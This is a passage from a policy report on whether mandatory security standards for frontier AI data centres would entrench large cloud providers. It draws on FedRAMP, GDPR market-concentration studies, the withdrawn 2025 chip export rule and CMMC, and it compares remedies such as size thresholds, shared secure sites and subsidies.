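The program has since added a path called FedRAMP 20x that doesn't require a sponsor, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports an official estimate that authorization now takes about five weeks, down from more than a year. The program approved 49 services in fiscal 2024, and FedRAMP (2025) counted 118 in the first ten months of fiscal 2025.

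Part of that increase came from FedRAMP assigning nearly its entire staff to clear a backlog. The totals count products, so they do not show how many belonged to small companies. Still, the change suggests that a regulator can remove some of the advantage of size by changing its own procedures. This would be harder for an SL5 campus, where inspectors have to test walls and watch guards instead of reading automated reports.

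### Market concentration after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the legal risk of handling personal data when it took effect in May 2018. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement before and after that date.

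One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and from gains in the relative shares of companies owned by Facebook and Google.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a privacy rule could help large companies because they have more resources for compliance and because business customers may prefer them for their better products. Customer preference could have the same effect in AI even if every cloud provider could afford the mandate. For example, a bank that must choose a certified data center may pick the most familiar provider.

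Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Another team followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that Google gained market share while most other firms lost it, according to the Fox Business article *Google consolidated market share after European privacy law*.

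Both studies are about websites choosing software, which they can switch in an afternoon. Tenants of AI campuses sign multiyear contracts, so an early shift toward the largest clouds could take much longer to reverse.

### The 2025 chip export rule

The short-lived US chip export rule of January 2025 came closest to making security a condition for building AI data centers. Companies based in the United States or a group of close allies could apply for a status that let them build in most of the world without a license for each shipment. They had to meet security standards, keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

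That 7 percent limit directly favored larger companies. A cloud provider with 2 million advanced chips could have put 140,000 in one such country, while a provider with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there, enough for a site of about 12 megawatts. Companies without the status mostly had to share a quota of about 50,000 chips per country through 2027, although some could apply for a separate status with its own limit.

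Many observers expected Microsoft, Amazon and Google to qualify most easily. When the rule came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could meet the rule's security standards. The next month he urged the new administration to keep those standards but remove the limits on quantity for friendly countries. Oracle, whose cloud was smaller, attacked the whole rule and predicted it would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers.

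The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies would have had to comply, so the rule left no evidence of its effect on market shares. Its design is still a useful warning. The part that most clearly favored large companies was a quota based on their existing size, which a regulator could have left out without weakening the security standards.

### Why the effect might be small

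Few companies build frontier facilities, so a mandate would have few smaller competitors to drive out. Belfield estimates that regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because almost no one else can afford training runs that cost billions of dollars.

This reply weakens if smaller companies can catch up. Belfield says the argument would weaken if scaling stopped working, if better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if companies could train models across many scattered sites. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a strong model on about 2,000 chips, less than half a percent of the number in the model facility. The largest companies can use the same methods to train still better models, so training the most advanced models may stay expensive. But a mandate can entrench a small group of leading companies even if it did not create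 that group.

A size threshold would exempt companies below it, but lawmakers have to choose what to measure. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue the previous year. The draft's data center security guidelines would be voluntary, but a mandate could use the same definition.

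The number of operations is a poor way to separate the largest campuses from smaller ones, because chips have become so fast. If each chip performs 2.5 quadrillion operations a second and training uses a third of that speed, the model facility would reach 10^26 operations in about two and a half days, and the $4 billion campus would take less than a month. A threshold meant for the largest companies in 2023 would therefore now cover sites a tenth the size of the largest, unless lawmakers raised it regularly.

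A rule based on revenue could miss companies that need high security, because a company with no sales can still have a model worth stealing. Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product.

Thresholds can also fail to protect small companies from requirements their customers impose. CSIS reports that large defense contractors have demanded Level 2 certification from small suppliers whose work does not call for it, in case the contractors later need to share sensitive information with them. A frontier lab could likewise require every supplier of software or cooling equipment to meet the lab's own standard.

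A common standard could give smaller companies a way to prove that they are secure. Without one, customers have to rely on reputation, which favors established companies. The Foundation for American Innovation found that no suitable standard is ready, so labs and operators have to treat these sites like ordinary data centers or invent their own controls. It recommends adapting existing NIST controls, which smaller companies could also use. However, a company that had to wait a year for an inspection would be unable to prove its security in the meantime.

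Developers that cannot build a secure campus can rent part of one. Microsoft (2024) points out that thousands of AI developers, including startups, already use data centers that others own, and that smaller specialized companies operate some of those facilities. Renting would remove most of the fixed-cost penalty. A developer that needed a tenth of a secured gigawatt campus would pay a tenth of the fixed costs, saving about $157 million a year over securing its own site.

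Renting secure space depends on finding a landlord that has room and can be trusted. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI models or own stakes in companies that do, so a tenant may be renting from a competitor. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud partner sensitive information. A mandate would make tenants more dependent on their landlords if only a few landlords qualified. An air gap would also rule out tenants that serve public customers.

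### Limiting the advantage

The table gives an estimate of the most each remedy could save the $4 billion campus, whose bill in the middle case is about $315 million a year.

| Remedy | Largest saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | the whole bill | Leaves the site's models unprotected |
| Later deadline | the whole bill for each year of delay | Leaves the same gap for a limited time |
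| Shared secure site | $157 million a year | Needs a landlord that tenants can trust |
| Aid scaled to size | $157 million a year | Pays companies to keep sites that may be too small |
| Published designs | about $50 million a year | One flaw could affect every site |

Thresholds and late deadlines save the most money but reduce security the most. A published list of exempt companies would also show hostile states which labs are easiest to attack. A threshold is safest when it depends on how dangerous a model would be if stolen, regardless of who owns it. That danger is harder to measure than computing power or revenue, and companies may not know it until after training. A temporary threshold based on computing power, which officials update every year, is probably the most workable substitute.

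Phased deadlines work better when they match inspection capacity. The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years to give the assessment industry time to grow, but GAO warned that officials had not shown whether there would be enough assessors. An AI regulator could set deadlines based on how many qualified inspectors it has. It could also inspect the sites with the most dangerous models first, rather than in the order companies apply, which would favor those with the largest legal departments.

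Shared sites are the best option for companies that need only part of a campus, because they cut those companies' costs without lowering the security standard. The government could own them, as in Nevo's plan for SL5 campuses, or license a private operator that does not develop models. If a hyperscaler ran one, the license could require it to offer competitors the same prices and terms as its own AI teams, and to keep tenants' data away from those teams. Regulators would have to check compliance, since an owner could quietly favor its own teams, for example by giving them the newest chips first.

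Published designs are cheap, and designs approved in advance would shorten accreditation and reduce software costs. Smaller companies and independent experts should help write those designs so that the approved version does not depend on one hyperscaler's chips or software.

Aid could cover the fixed costs that a small site cannot spread over enough chips. CSIS suggests offering small defense contractors ten-year loans for one-time certification costs, with the loans repaid gradually through contract prices. Loans would suit a promising AI company that is short of cash, but they would not remove the higher cost per chip. Grants would remove it, but they would encourage companies to build many small secure sites instead of sharing a large one. For the $4 billion campus, closing the whole gap would cost taxpayers $157 million a year, or about $2,700 per chip.
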